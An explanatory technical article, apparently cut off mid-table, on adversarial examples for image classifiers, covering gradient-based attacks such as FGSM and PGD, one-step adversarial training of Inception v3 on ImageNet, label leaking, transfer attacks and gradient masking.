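# Cascade and ensemble adversarial training against iterative and transferred attacks

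## Adversarial examples, attacks and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In image classification, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training is a defence that trains a model on such altered images with their correct labels. Its variants differ mainly in where the altered images come from. Some use the model being trained to compute new ones for each mini-batch (the small group of images used for one update of the weights). Ensemble adversarial training adds images that fool other, already trained networks. Cascade adversarial training takes them from an already adversarially trained network.

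Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that later work quickly shows most proposed defences against adversarial examples to be incorrect, and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing. A figure such as "70% accuracy under attack" means little unless the reader knows how large a change the attacker could make, what the attacker knew about the model, and how thoroughly the attacker searched for a change that would fool it.

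### The loss, its gradient and the budget

A classifier with weights θ takes an image as a list of numbers x, one per pixel, or three per pixel in colour. It returns a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly these probabilities fit the true label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y, so it is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

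Training changes θ to lower the average loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one entry for each pixel value in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel value increased. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, computes ∇ₓL with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

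Most work on these defences limits the attacker by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. With a budget of ε, each pixel can change independently by up to ε in either direction, so the permitted images fill a box around x. Papers express ε on different scales. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses pixel levels from 0 to 255, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) uses fractions such as 16/256, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses decimals on a range from 0 to 1.

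| Budget as published | Share of the full range | Levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 16/256 | 0.0625 | about 16 |
| 0.031 (or 8/256) | 0.031 | about 8 |
| 0.015 | 0.015 | about 4 |
| 0.3 (MNIST) | 0.3 | about 77 |

Real attackers need not stay within an ℓ∞ bound, and Carlini and colleagues call this and similar bounds highly limited as models of real threats. They still defend using it, arguing that a model that fails within the bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

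The experiments repeatedly use three image datasets. MNIST contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on its validation set of 50,000 images.

The MNIST budget of 0.3 is much larger than the others, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people still read the digits easily after changes of roughly that size. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding each pixel to black or white makes models about as robust as adversarial training does. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defense will work on photographs.

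### One-step and iterative attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes one gradient and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no permitted change would increase it more. FGSM also finds the exact worst-case change for logistic regression, a linear classifier.

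Adversarial perturbations do harm because many small pixel changes add up. Suppose one unit in a network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. Moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. With ε = 0.031 and m = 0.01, the shift is 0.0006 for two pixel values and 0.95 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

The single-step least-likely class method (Step-LL), which Kurakin and colleagues preferred for training on ImageNet, pushes the image towards the class that the model considers least probable, y_LL:

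x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

The minus sign is there because the attacker wants to lower the loss for this wrong class. The true label does not appear in the formula.

Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) repeats the step with a smaller size α, and recomputes the gradient each time at the point it has reached:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Clip moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the nearest value within that limit. A second clip, which one-step attacks also need, keeps pixels within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues changed pixels by one level per step and used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which gives 20 steps for ε = 16. Replacing the true label with y_LL and the plus sign with a minus sign gives the iterative version of Step-LL.

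Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general name for this family, since clipping projects the image back onto the box. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established the standard form, which starts from a random point in the box instead of from the clean image. An attacker can restart the attack several times and keep the best result.

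### A two-pixel example

Take an image of two pixels, both at level 100, and a classifier with two classes. Let u and v be the changes to the two pixels, in levels, and let the score of the true class exceed the other score by the margin

s = 1 − 0.3u − 0.1v + 0.08uv

A positive margin s means a correct prediction. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises as the margin falls. The budget is 4 levels.

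At the clean image, the gradient of the loss is about (0.081, 0.027). Both components are positive, so FGSM brightens both pixels by 4, even though the first component is three times the second. The product term then counteracts the attack, so the margin drops only to 0.68 and the classifier still classifies the image correctly.

I-FGSM with three steps of 2 levels each starts in the same direction. The first step reaches (102, 102), where the gradient for the second pixel has changed sign, so the second step darkens that pixel and brightens the first again. The third step takes the first pixel to 106, and clipping returns it to 104.

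| Point | Pixels | Margin | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (100, 100) | 1.00 | 0.31 | right |
| FGSM, one step of 4 | (104, 104) | 0.68 | 0.41 | right |
| I-FGSM, step 1 | (102, 102) | 0.52 | 0.47 | right |
| I-FGSM, step 2 | (104, 100) | −0.20 | 0.80 | wrong |
| I-FGSM, step 3, after clipping | (104, 98) | −0.64 | 1.06 | wrong |

Iteration has an advantage in this example only because the term 0.08uv makes the margin curved. Without that term, the margin would be linear, and FGSM would reach the margin's lowest value in the box, −0.6, in its single step.

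### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues state the aim of adversarial training as one objective:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted perturbation δ that maximises the loss for the current weights. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. If training could bring the average worst-case loss close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would succeed.

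In practice, adversarial training runs an attack on each mini-batch, treats the resulting images as the worst case, and updates the weights on them. One-step training approximates the inner maximum with a single gradient step, while PGD training uses several. Many versions also keep clean images in the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues, for instance, gave clean and FGSM images equal weight.

The inner maximum cannot be found exactly because the loss of a deep network, as a function of the pixels, has many separate peaks. Even the two-pixel classifier's loss has two peaks. Its worst permitted image is (104, 96), with a margin of −1.08, and a fourth step of I-FGSM would reach it. An attack that starts at (97, 104) moves to the corner (96, 104) and stays there, because every small permitted move from that corner lowers the loss. The margin there is 0.52, so the prediction is correct.

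With two pixels, one can check all 81 whole-level images in the box. For a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 8 levels allows up to 17 options for each of 3,072 values, so the number of combinations can have about 3,780 digits. A general shortcut is unlikely because, according to *RobustBlack* (2024), computing exact robustness for boxes of this kind is NP-hard even for single-layer networks.

Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that the approximation is nonetheless good. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients will not find much higher loss maxima than PGD does, though they conceded that isolated higher maxima could exist. This evidence is for many-step PGD with random starts, so it does not show that a single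 step approximates the maximum well.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model sets out an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The usual goal is any wrong label, though a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder. The budget fixes the capabilities. For knowledge, Tramèr and colleagues define three attackers:

- A white-box attacker has the trained parameters, the architecture, the training data, the training procedure and even the random numbers used in training.
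- A non-interactive black-box attacker knows the architecture and the training procedure, including any defence in it, and can draw images from the same distribution. This attacker never sees the parameters and sends the target no queries. The remaining option is to train a local model, attack that one with white-box methods, and hand the resulting images to the target. This is a transfer attack.
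- An interactive black-box attacker has the same knowledge and can also submit images to the target, read off the predicted labels, and choose the next query accordingly. If the target returns class scores as well, small trial changes to the pixels yield an estimate of its gradient.

Authors use the term "black-box" differently. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attacker as one who can only observe the target's outputs, which is close to the interactive attacker above. Tramèr and colleagues measured the "black-box robustness" of ensemble adversarial training against transfer attacks only. Their test attackers were slightly stronger than the definition allows, because the local models had the same training data as the target.

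A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. When a transfer attack beats a white-box attack on the same model, Athalye and colleagues therefore take it as a sign that the white-box attack is not working properly, often because of gradient masking. In gradient masking, the model's gradient misleads attacks even though successful perturbations exist nearby.

Transfer attacks are possible because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, with Step-LL at 16 levels. The network erred on 22.0% of clean images, on 69.6% when the perturbations came from its own gradient, and on 43.8% when they came from another undefended network, Inception v4.

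Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. A perturbation only needs to be large enough and to point roughly along the gradient of the loss, so one that raises the loss of one network will usually raise the loss of another with similar weights. To test this, they made adversarial MNIST images on a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function network, which is much less linear. On images that both the deep network and the second model misclassified, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time.

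The account assumes that a network is nearly linear around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this, reporting that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Transfer strictly requires only that the two networks' losses rise in a shared direction, so this result does not rule out the idea that the networks learn similar functions. That idea does not predict a given attack's transfer rate, and one-step and iterative perturbations differ in how well they transfer.

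### Reading the results

Some papers report error and others accuracy; the two sum to 100%. On ImageNet, top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose true class gets the model's highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose true class is among the five highest. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Images that the model misclassifies without any attack normally count as errors too. A model that falls from 80% clean accuracy to 60% robust accuracy therefore misclassifies a quarter of the images it classified correctly before the attack.

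With several attacks there are several ways to combine them, and Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, shows how far apart the answers can be with two images and two attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Best attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Image 2 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Error | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If n attacks each fool a different one of n images, the average error over attacks and the error under the worst single attack are both 1/n, or 50% for two images. The per-image error, which counts an image as misclassified if any attack fools it, is 100%. Athalye and colleagues recommend the per-image error for this reason. It suits an attacker who can check which attempt succeeded, but it may be too pessimistic for one who can only transfer perturbations and so cannot check.

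Tramèr and colleagues report the worst case over 20 transferred attacks. A competition at the 2017 NIPS conference instead scored defences by their average accuracy over all submitted attacks, so a defence could rank high despite failing badly against one attack.

However the attacks are combined, the resulting robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, which counts only images for which no perturbation within the budget works. A successful attack proves that an image should be excluded from the count, but a better search might also succeed on some of the images that remain. For the two-pixel image, FGSM alone would give a robust accuracy of 100%, and I-FGSM would give 0%.

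Accuracy also falls with stronger attacks, though much more gradually, in the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. At a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Certified methods give lower bounds on robust accuracy instead of upper bounds, by proving mathematically that no perturbation of certain images can succeed. According to *RobustBench* (2020), these lower bounds are often far below the true value.

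An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and how close that bound is to the true value depends on the attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack by altering the defended model so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then running the same attack on it. If the attack finds none, it is too weak to support any claim about the original defence.

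## The 2016 ImageNet experiment with one-step examples in every mini-batch

Before 2016, researchers had tested defences against adversarial examples only on fairly small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google Brain and OpenAI, applied adversarial training to ImageNet. They used Inception v3, a convolutional network that takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels. It has 23.8 million parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Model card for inception_v3.tf_adv_in1k*, which offers an adversarially trained copy for download. Kurakin's team trained the network on 50 machines in parallel, each with mini-batches of 32 images, for about 150,000 updates. Tramèr and colleagues count this as 187 passes through the training set.

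### One update of the network

Each machine repeats the following procedure:

1. Draw m = 32 images and their labels from the training set.
2. For k = 16 of these images, draw a budget ε at random and compute a Step-LL perturbation of that size on the network as it currently stands.
3. Replace the 16 clean images with their perturbed versions, keeping the correct labels. The other 16 images stay clean.
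4. Compute the loss over all 32 images and update the weights once.

The next mini-batch needs new perturbations because the weights have changed. The earlier method of Goodfellow and colleagues included both the clean and perturbed versions of each image in the loss. The 2016 experiment uses only one version of each image, so the mini-batch size stays at 32.

One-step perturbations increase the computation per update by only about half. An ordinary update needs one forward and one backward pass for each of the 32 images, and the perturbations need 16 more of each. The forward pass used to compute the gradient also identifies the least likely class. An iterative attack takes 20 steps at ε = 16, so perturbing the same 16 images would need 320 extra passes in each direction, and an update would take 11 times as much computation as in ordinary training.

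The perturbation size ε varies because networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only to perturbations of that size. Kurakin and colleagues got their best results by drawing ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, redrawing any value beyond 16 in either direction, and taking the absolute value. The average ε is about 5.8 levels and only 28% of draws exceed 8, so most training perturbations are much smaller than the 16 levels used in the hardest test.

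For the first 10,000 updates, the team trained on clean images only. This let them start many experiments from the same partly trained network. Delaying adversarial training further, up to 40,000 updates, lowered accuracy on large perturbations by as much as 4 points.

### The weighted loss

The loss has separate settings for the number of adversarial images, k, and for the weight of each one, λ:

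Loss = [ Σ L(clean images) + λ · Σ L(adversarial images) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

Kurakin and colleagues set λ to 0.3. The denominator is then 16 + 0.3 × 16 = 16 + 4.8 = 20.8. The adversarial images make up half of the mini-batch but carry only 4.8/20.8, or about 23%, of the weight. If the average loss were 1.0 on the clean images and 2.0 on the adversarial ones, the total would be (16 + 9.6)/20.8 = 1.23, whereas equal weighting would give 1.5.

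The team also varied k and tested each network on clean images and on Step-LL images. The second column below gives the adversarial share of the loss if λ stays at 0.3.

| Adversarial images per 32 | Share of the loss | Clean accuracy | Step-LL accuracy, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
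| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Four adversarial images per mini-batch produce most of the gain in accuracy under attack without reducing accuracy on clean images. Using more than 16 adds at most 0.6 points under attack and lowers clean accuracy by up to 1.3 points, so the team settled on 16.

### Why clean and adversarial images share a batch

Kurakin and colleagues recommended batch normalisation for adversarial training at this scale. A batch normalisation layer subtracts each feature's mean over the mini-batch and divides by its standard deviation. At test time, the layer uses running averages from training, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on the others. They found that adversarial training worked only if each batch contained both clean and adversarial images.

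The running averages may explain this. Suppose a feature averages 1.0 on clean images and 1.4 on adversarial ones. If the two kinds came in separate batches, the layer would centre both at 0 during training. In testing, it would subtract the running mean of about 1.2, which puts clean images at −0.2 and adversarial images at +0.2. The later layers would not have been trained on inputs shifted in this way. With mixed batches, the layer also subtracts about 1.2 during training, so the later layers are trained on these shifted inputs.

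Later experiments with multi-step examples found that including clean images in training can reduce robustness. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with 30-step PGD examples at ε = 16, then attacked it with 2,000 steps of PGD towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Robust accuracy was 20.9% after training on clean and adversarial images together, and 39.2% after training on adversarial images alone. Most of this gap disappeared when the two kinds of image no longer shared normalisation statistics. Mixed training reached 38.3% with separate batch normalisation layers for each kind, and 39.0% with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image alone.

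Xie and Yuille explain this by treating clean and adversarial images as two different domains and arguing that a single layer estimates their combined statistics badly. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) supports them by showing that running means and variances differ significantly between a network trained only on clean images and one trained only on adversarial images. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) disputes the explanation, because random noise of the same size shifts the statistics from their clean values about as far as adversarial perturbations do. It proposes instead that the network has two tasks to learn, accuracy on clean images and robustness.

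Neither account gives much reason to doubt the 2016 choice to mix clean and adversarial images for one-step training. In the table above, removing all clean images raises Step-LL accuracy by only 0.4 points. Xie and Yuille found that models trained on mixed batches could still become robust at a budget of 8 levels, and most of the budgets drawn in 2016 were smaller.

### Accuracy under one-step and iterative attacks

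The next table shows top-1 accuracy at ε = 16 for the undefended network and the one trained on Step-LL examples. The basic iterative method is the paper's name for I-FGSM, and the iterative least-likely method repeats Step-LL in small steps.

| Test images | Undefended | Trained on Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Step-LL | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely | 0.7% | 1.5% |

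Adversarial training raised the network's accuracy against the attack used in training by 44.4 points, to within 3.7 points of its clean accuracy. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 points. In the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training had instead reduced the clean test error, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, making the training data harder to fit closely. This helps on a small dataset, where the main danger is overfitting. On ImageNet, even the best networks of the time made many errors on their own training images, so a regulariser could add more error than it removed.

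The training gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points under the least-likely version and fell by 2.7 points under the basic version, a drop too large to be explained by sampling error on 50,000 validation images. The largest gain was under the least-likely version at a budget of two levels, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 29.1%.

The most successful attack gives the tightest upper bound on the trained network's robust accuracy, which is at most 1.5% at ε = 16. The 73.9% accuracy under Step-LL overstates robust accuracy by more than 72 points.

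The Step-LL results alone show that the attack overstates the trained network's robustness. The network's accuracy was 73.5% at ε = 2, 74.0% at 4, 74.5% at 8 and 73.9% at 16. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because every image permitted at ε = 2 is also permitted at ε = 8, so the attack must be missing effective perturbations at the larger budgets. The undefended network's accuracy also rose, from 27.2% at ε = 4 to 29.5% at ε = 16, so part of the problem is that one step is a crude search.

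### Iterative training, larger networks and other activations

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples. This took a lot of computation, significantly reduced clean accuracy, and did not make the network robust. They thought that resisting such a large class of inputs might require much larger models.

Kurakin and Goodfellow later returned to the problem with Kannan in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), the first paper to scale PGD training to ImageNet, again with Inception v3. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) then reported 42.6% accuracy against a 2,000-step PGD attack. Network size may therefore not have been the main obstacle. Another possible obstacle is that clean and adversarial images shared normalisation statistics, if the failed runs used the same mixed batches as the successful ones. When Xie and Yuille weakened their training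 attack from 30 steps to 5, mixed training ended with about 0% robust accuracy, while training on adversarial images alone still reached 35.9%. The network and the attack differed from those of 2016, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Network size affected robustness to one-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues made Inception v3 deeper by adding two blocks of layers. Adversarial training reduced the deeper network's clean accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the standard network. At ε = 2, the deeper network's Step-LL accuracy was 75.4%, compared with 73.5% for the standard one. At ε = 16, both networks kept about 95% of their clean accuracy, so the deeper network had hardly any advantage beyond its higher clean accuracy.

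A more controlled experiment kept the architecture fixed and multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Since wider networks were also more accurate on clean images, the measure was the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy:

- Without adversarial training, robustness peaked at an intermediate width and declined on either side.
- With it, robustness rose steadily with width, and at double width the ratio approached 1 for one-step attacks.
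- Under iterative attacks, the adversarially trained networks mostly improved with width too, with some exceptions, but none came near a ratio of 1.

Xie and Yuille later found a similar benefit from depth in multi-step training. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, while the same change in ordinary training added only 0.5 points of clean accuracy.

Changing the activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each unit's output, helped a little against iterative attacks. The standard choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Kurakin and colleagues tried a variant that shrinks large positive values back towards zero. Its strongest form raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely attack from 8.0% to 25.8% at ε = 4, but only from 1.6% to 2.4% at ε = 16. It also lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on clean images and by nearly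 10 points under Step-LL at ε = 16.

### Label leaking

The choice of Step-LL over the better-known FGSM came from an odd result. When the team trained and tested with FGSM, the network was more accurate on the adversarial images than on the clean ones:

| Training and test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
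| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

At ε = 16, the FGSM attack raised accuracy on the 50,000 validation images by 10.4 points. Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and its single step changes the image in a way so simple and predictable that a network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it.

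Logistic regression is a simple example of how this can happen. With labels y of +1 or −1 and weights w, the sign of the loss gradient is −y · sign(w). FGSM therefore adds the pattern −ε · sign(w) to every image with label +1, and the opposite pattern to every image with label −1. A more flexible classifier trained on these images could ignore their content and check which pattern is present. A deep network's gradient varies from image to image, so its patterns are less uniform, but the accuracies above suggest that they are still regular enough for the network to exploit. Step-LL does not use the true label, so its perturbations do not reveal it directly.

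The paper also counts a single image's label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the perturbation was computed with the true label, but incorrectly when it was computed without it. By this definition, the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3. Its error was still higher on adversarial images than on clean ones, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking.

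The remedy for testing is to avoid one-step attacks that use the true label. An evaluator can substitute the network's own predicted label in FGSM, or use Step-LL. For training, Kurakin and colleagues recommend Step-LL or a version that steps towards a random class. They compared several methods after 90,000 updates, using FGSM at ε = 16 as the test:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 16 |
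|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 36.7% |
| FGSM, true label | 74.9% | 83.2% (inflated by leaking) |
| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4% | 40.0% |
| Step towards a random class | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| Step-LL | 76.3% | 72.2% |
| Random noise of one size, random signs | 76.5% | 32.7% |

Using the predicted label prevents label leaking in a test, but training with it improved on the undefended network by only 3.3 points. Training with random noise was slightly worse than no defence.

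*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) questions part of this account. It reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the true label. It proposes that, after one-step training, the gradients at a clean image and at its perturbed version can point in somewhat opposite directions. A step along the clean image's gradient would then lower the loss instead of raising it, whichever label the attacker used.

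The 2016 numbers are consistent with this explanation. In the experiment that varied k, the network trained with 16 adversarial images per batch scored 73.8% under Step-LL at ε = 2 and 76.1% at ε = 8, although the Step-LL formula does not include the true label. Something other than the label must make larger perturbations easier to classify. But only FGSM training raised accuracy about ten points above the clean level in these experiments, so access to the true label probably explains most of the effect with FGSM.

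*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) rejects the remedy for a different reason. It argues that robustness requires training on strong attacks, and in its experiments FGSM did more damage than the least-likely and random-class versions, both to a normally trained network and to networks trained on each of the three attacks. The point about strength is fair, but an attack that is strong against an undefended network can still leak labels once a network has trained on it. Iterative examples avoid the choice between a strong attack and one that does not leak labels. Kurakin and colleagues saw no leaking with them, presumably because many steps give more varied and less predictable results, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) counts the absence of leaking as a significant advantage of PGD training over FGSM training.

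### Transfer rates and the case for black-box safety

The iterative attacks that defeated the trained network were white-box attacks, which an attacker without access to the model could not run directly. To find out what such an attacker could do, Kurakin and colleagues measured how well perturbations transfer between networks. They used four undefended networks: two Inception v3 networks trained from different random starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and an Inception v4.

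For each attack, they used one network, the source, to perturb 1,000 test images with ε = 16. They kept the images that the source classified correctly before the perturbation and misclassified after it. The transfer rate is the share of these images that the target network also misclassified. The last column of the table gives the target's error on all 1,000 images.

| Attack computed on the first Inception v3 | Error of the source | Transfer rate to the second Inception v3 | Transfer rate to Inception v4 | Error of the second Inception v3, all images |
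|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 46% | 33% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely | 100% | 13% | 9% | 32% |

Attacks that were more reliable against their source model transferred to other models less often. Kurakin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that an iterative attack may overfit to the particular weights of its source model, much as a model can overfit to its training data.

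How poorly iterative attacks transfer depends on the attack and the measure. The least-likely version transfers poorly on any measure. It raises the second Inception v3's error to 32%, only about ten points above that network's error on clean images. The basic version roughly matches FGSM in the last column, 51% to 52%, because its higher success rate on the source makes up for its lower transfer rate. But it causes a top-5 error of only 17%, compared with 28% for FGSM. An attacker can also raise transfer rates by using a larger perturbation budget. From ε = 8 to ε = 16, the number of images that fooled the source grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%.

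Kurakin and colleagues concluded from these rates that the weakness of iterative attacks in transfer "provides indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks". They argued that an attacker who cannot see the network's weights must compute perturbations on another network. Iterative perturbations, the only kind that defeats the trained network, mostly fail when transferred. One-step perturbations transfer well, but the trained network has learned to resist them, so neither kind should do much damage.

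The trained network resisted one-step perturbations computed from its own gradient, and the last part of the argument assumes that it would resist those computed from other networks' gradients equally well. The experiments did not test this assumption, because the transfer experiment included no adversarially trained network as either a source or a target. The claim about iterative attacks was also limited to the two versions tested, and *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) described iterative attacks that transfer better than one-step ones.

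In the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, the adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM images computed on itself, but 19.6% of those computed on an undefended network. If the network's own gradient were a good guide to its weaknesses, the first figure should have been higher. Tramèr and colleagues later found a much larger gap in the same direction for the ImageNet network, and traced it to a gradient that is a poor guide for attacks.

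## Why one-step training looked more robust than it was

Tramèr and colleagues tested the assumption behind the 2016 claim of black-box safety. They took the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on Step-LL examples, and trained a second ImageNet network, Inception ResNet v2, the same way. They concluded that both networks had learned to weaken the one-step attack, and that both were much less robust than their accuracy under that attack suggested.

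### Two ways to lower the one-step loss

The min-max objective asks for a low loss at the worst permitted image. One-step training puts the attack's output in place of that image, so it minimises

E[ L(θ, x′, y) ], where x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

A flexible enough network can bring this average close to zero in two very different ways:

- No permitted perturbation raises the loss much. The loss at x′ and the maximum loss in the box are both near zero, and the network is robust.
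- The loss at x′ is low but the maximum is far higher, because a single gradient describes the loss around x badly and the attack steps to the wrong place.

Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate global minimum. It exists because the weights θ determine both the loss at the perturbed image and, through the gradient, which perturbed image the attack produces. Weights that make the attack produce weak perturbations therefore lower the objective just as well as weights that resist strong ones. The paper compares this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour that its designer did not intend.

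Ordinary weight updates can lead to the degenerate solution even though they do not directly optimize for a weak attack. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that the sign function's derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for how the perturbation will change with the weights. Each update lowers the loss at the point the current gradient leads to, without taking the rest of the box into account. If the loss at that point keeps falling while the gradient at the clean image still points towards it, the loss between the two must rise and then fall.

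*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that FGSM and PGD attacks raised the loss by similar amounts at the start of FGSM training, but the gap between them was large by the end. Under PGD training, the gap was small at both stages.

### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker can change an image only along one direction, by an amount δ between −1 and 1, so the budget is 1. The loss is 0.5 + δ for δ between −0.1 and 0.1. It falls linearly from 0.6 at δ = 0.1 to 0.15 at δ = 1, and rises linearly from 0.4 at δ = −0.1 to 2.2 at δ = −1.

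The gradient at the clean image is +1, so FGSM moves to δ = 1. The loss there is 0.15, well below the clean loss of 0.5, so the attack has made the image easier to classify. (*SORA* (2026) describes "adversarial" images of this kind in later one-step training.)

Now suppose the attacker takes a random first step of 0.5 in either direction, computes the gradient there, and takes a second step of 0.5. At δ = 0.5 the loss falls to the right, so the second step returns to the clean image. At δ = −0.5 the loss rises to the left, so the second step reaches δ = −1.

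| Attack | Final δ | Loss | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 61% |
| FGSM | 1 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Random step to 0.5, then gradient step | 0 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Random step to −0.5, then gradient step | −1 | 2.20 | 11% |

The two random outcomes are equally likely, so the average loss is 1.35, nine times the FGSM loss.

A second network whose loss is 0.5 + 0.1δ throughout has the same clean loss as this one, but its one-step loss and maximum loss are both 0.6. The first network has a one-step loss of 0.15 and a maximum loss of 2.2, so one-step training favours it, while the min-max objective favours the second.

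An iterative attack that takes small steps from the clean image would also fail on the first network, because it would stop at the small peak near δ = 0.1. PGD from a uniformly random start would reach δ = −1 in 45% of attempts, and ten restarts would all miss it only about once in 400 times. With a real image, an attack has many more ways around a small peak, because it can change many more values (268,203 pixel values for Inception v3). This is presumably why the iterative attacks of 2016 succeeded even though they started at the clean image.

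### Measuring how badly one gradient describes the loss

Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss after a one-step attack with the loss after an iterative attack on 1,000 random test images to find out which of the two solutions the ImageNet networks had reached. They used the iterative loss to approximate the unknown maximum. For Inception v3, they also compared the directions of the two perturbations and measured the average length of the gradient.

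| Measurement | Undefended | Trained on Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| One-step loss as a share of iterative loss, Inception v3 | 19% | 7% |
| One-step loss as a share of iterative loss, Inception ResNet v2 | 17% | 8% |
| Cosine similarity of the two perturbations, Inception v3 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average gradient norm, Inception v3 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

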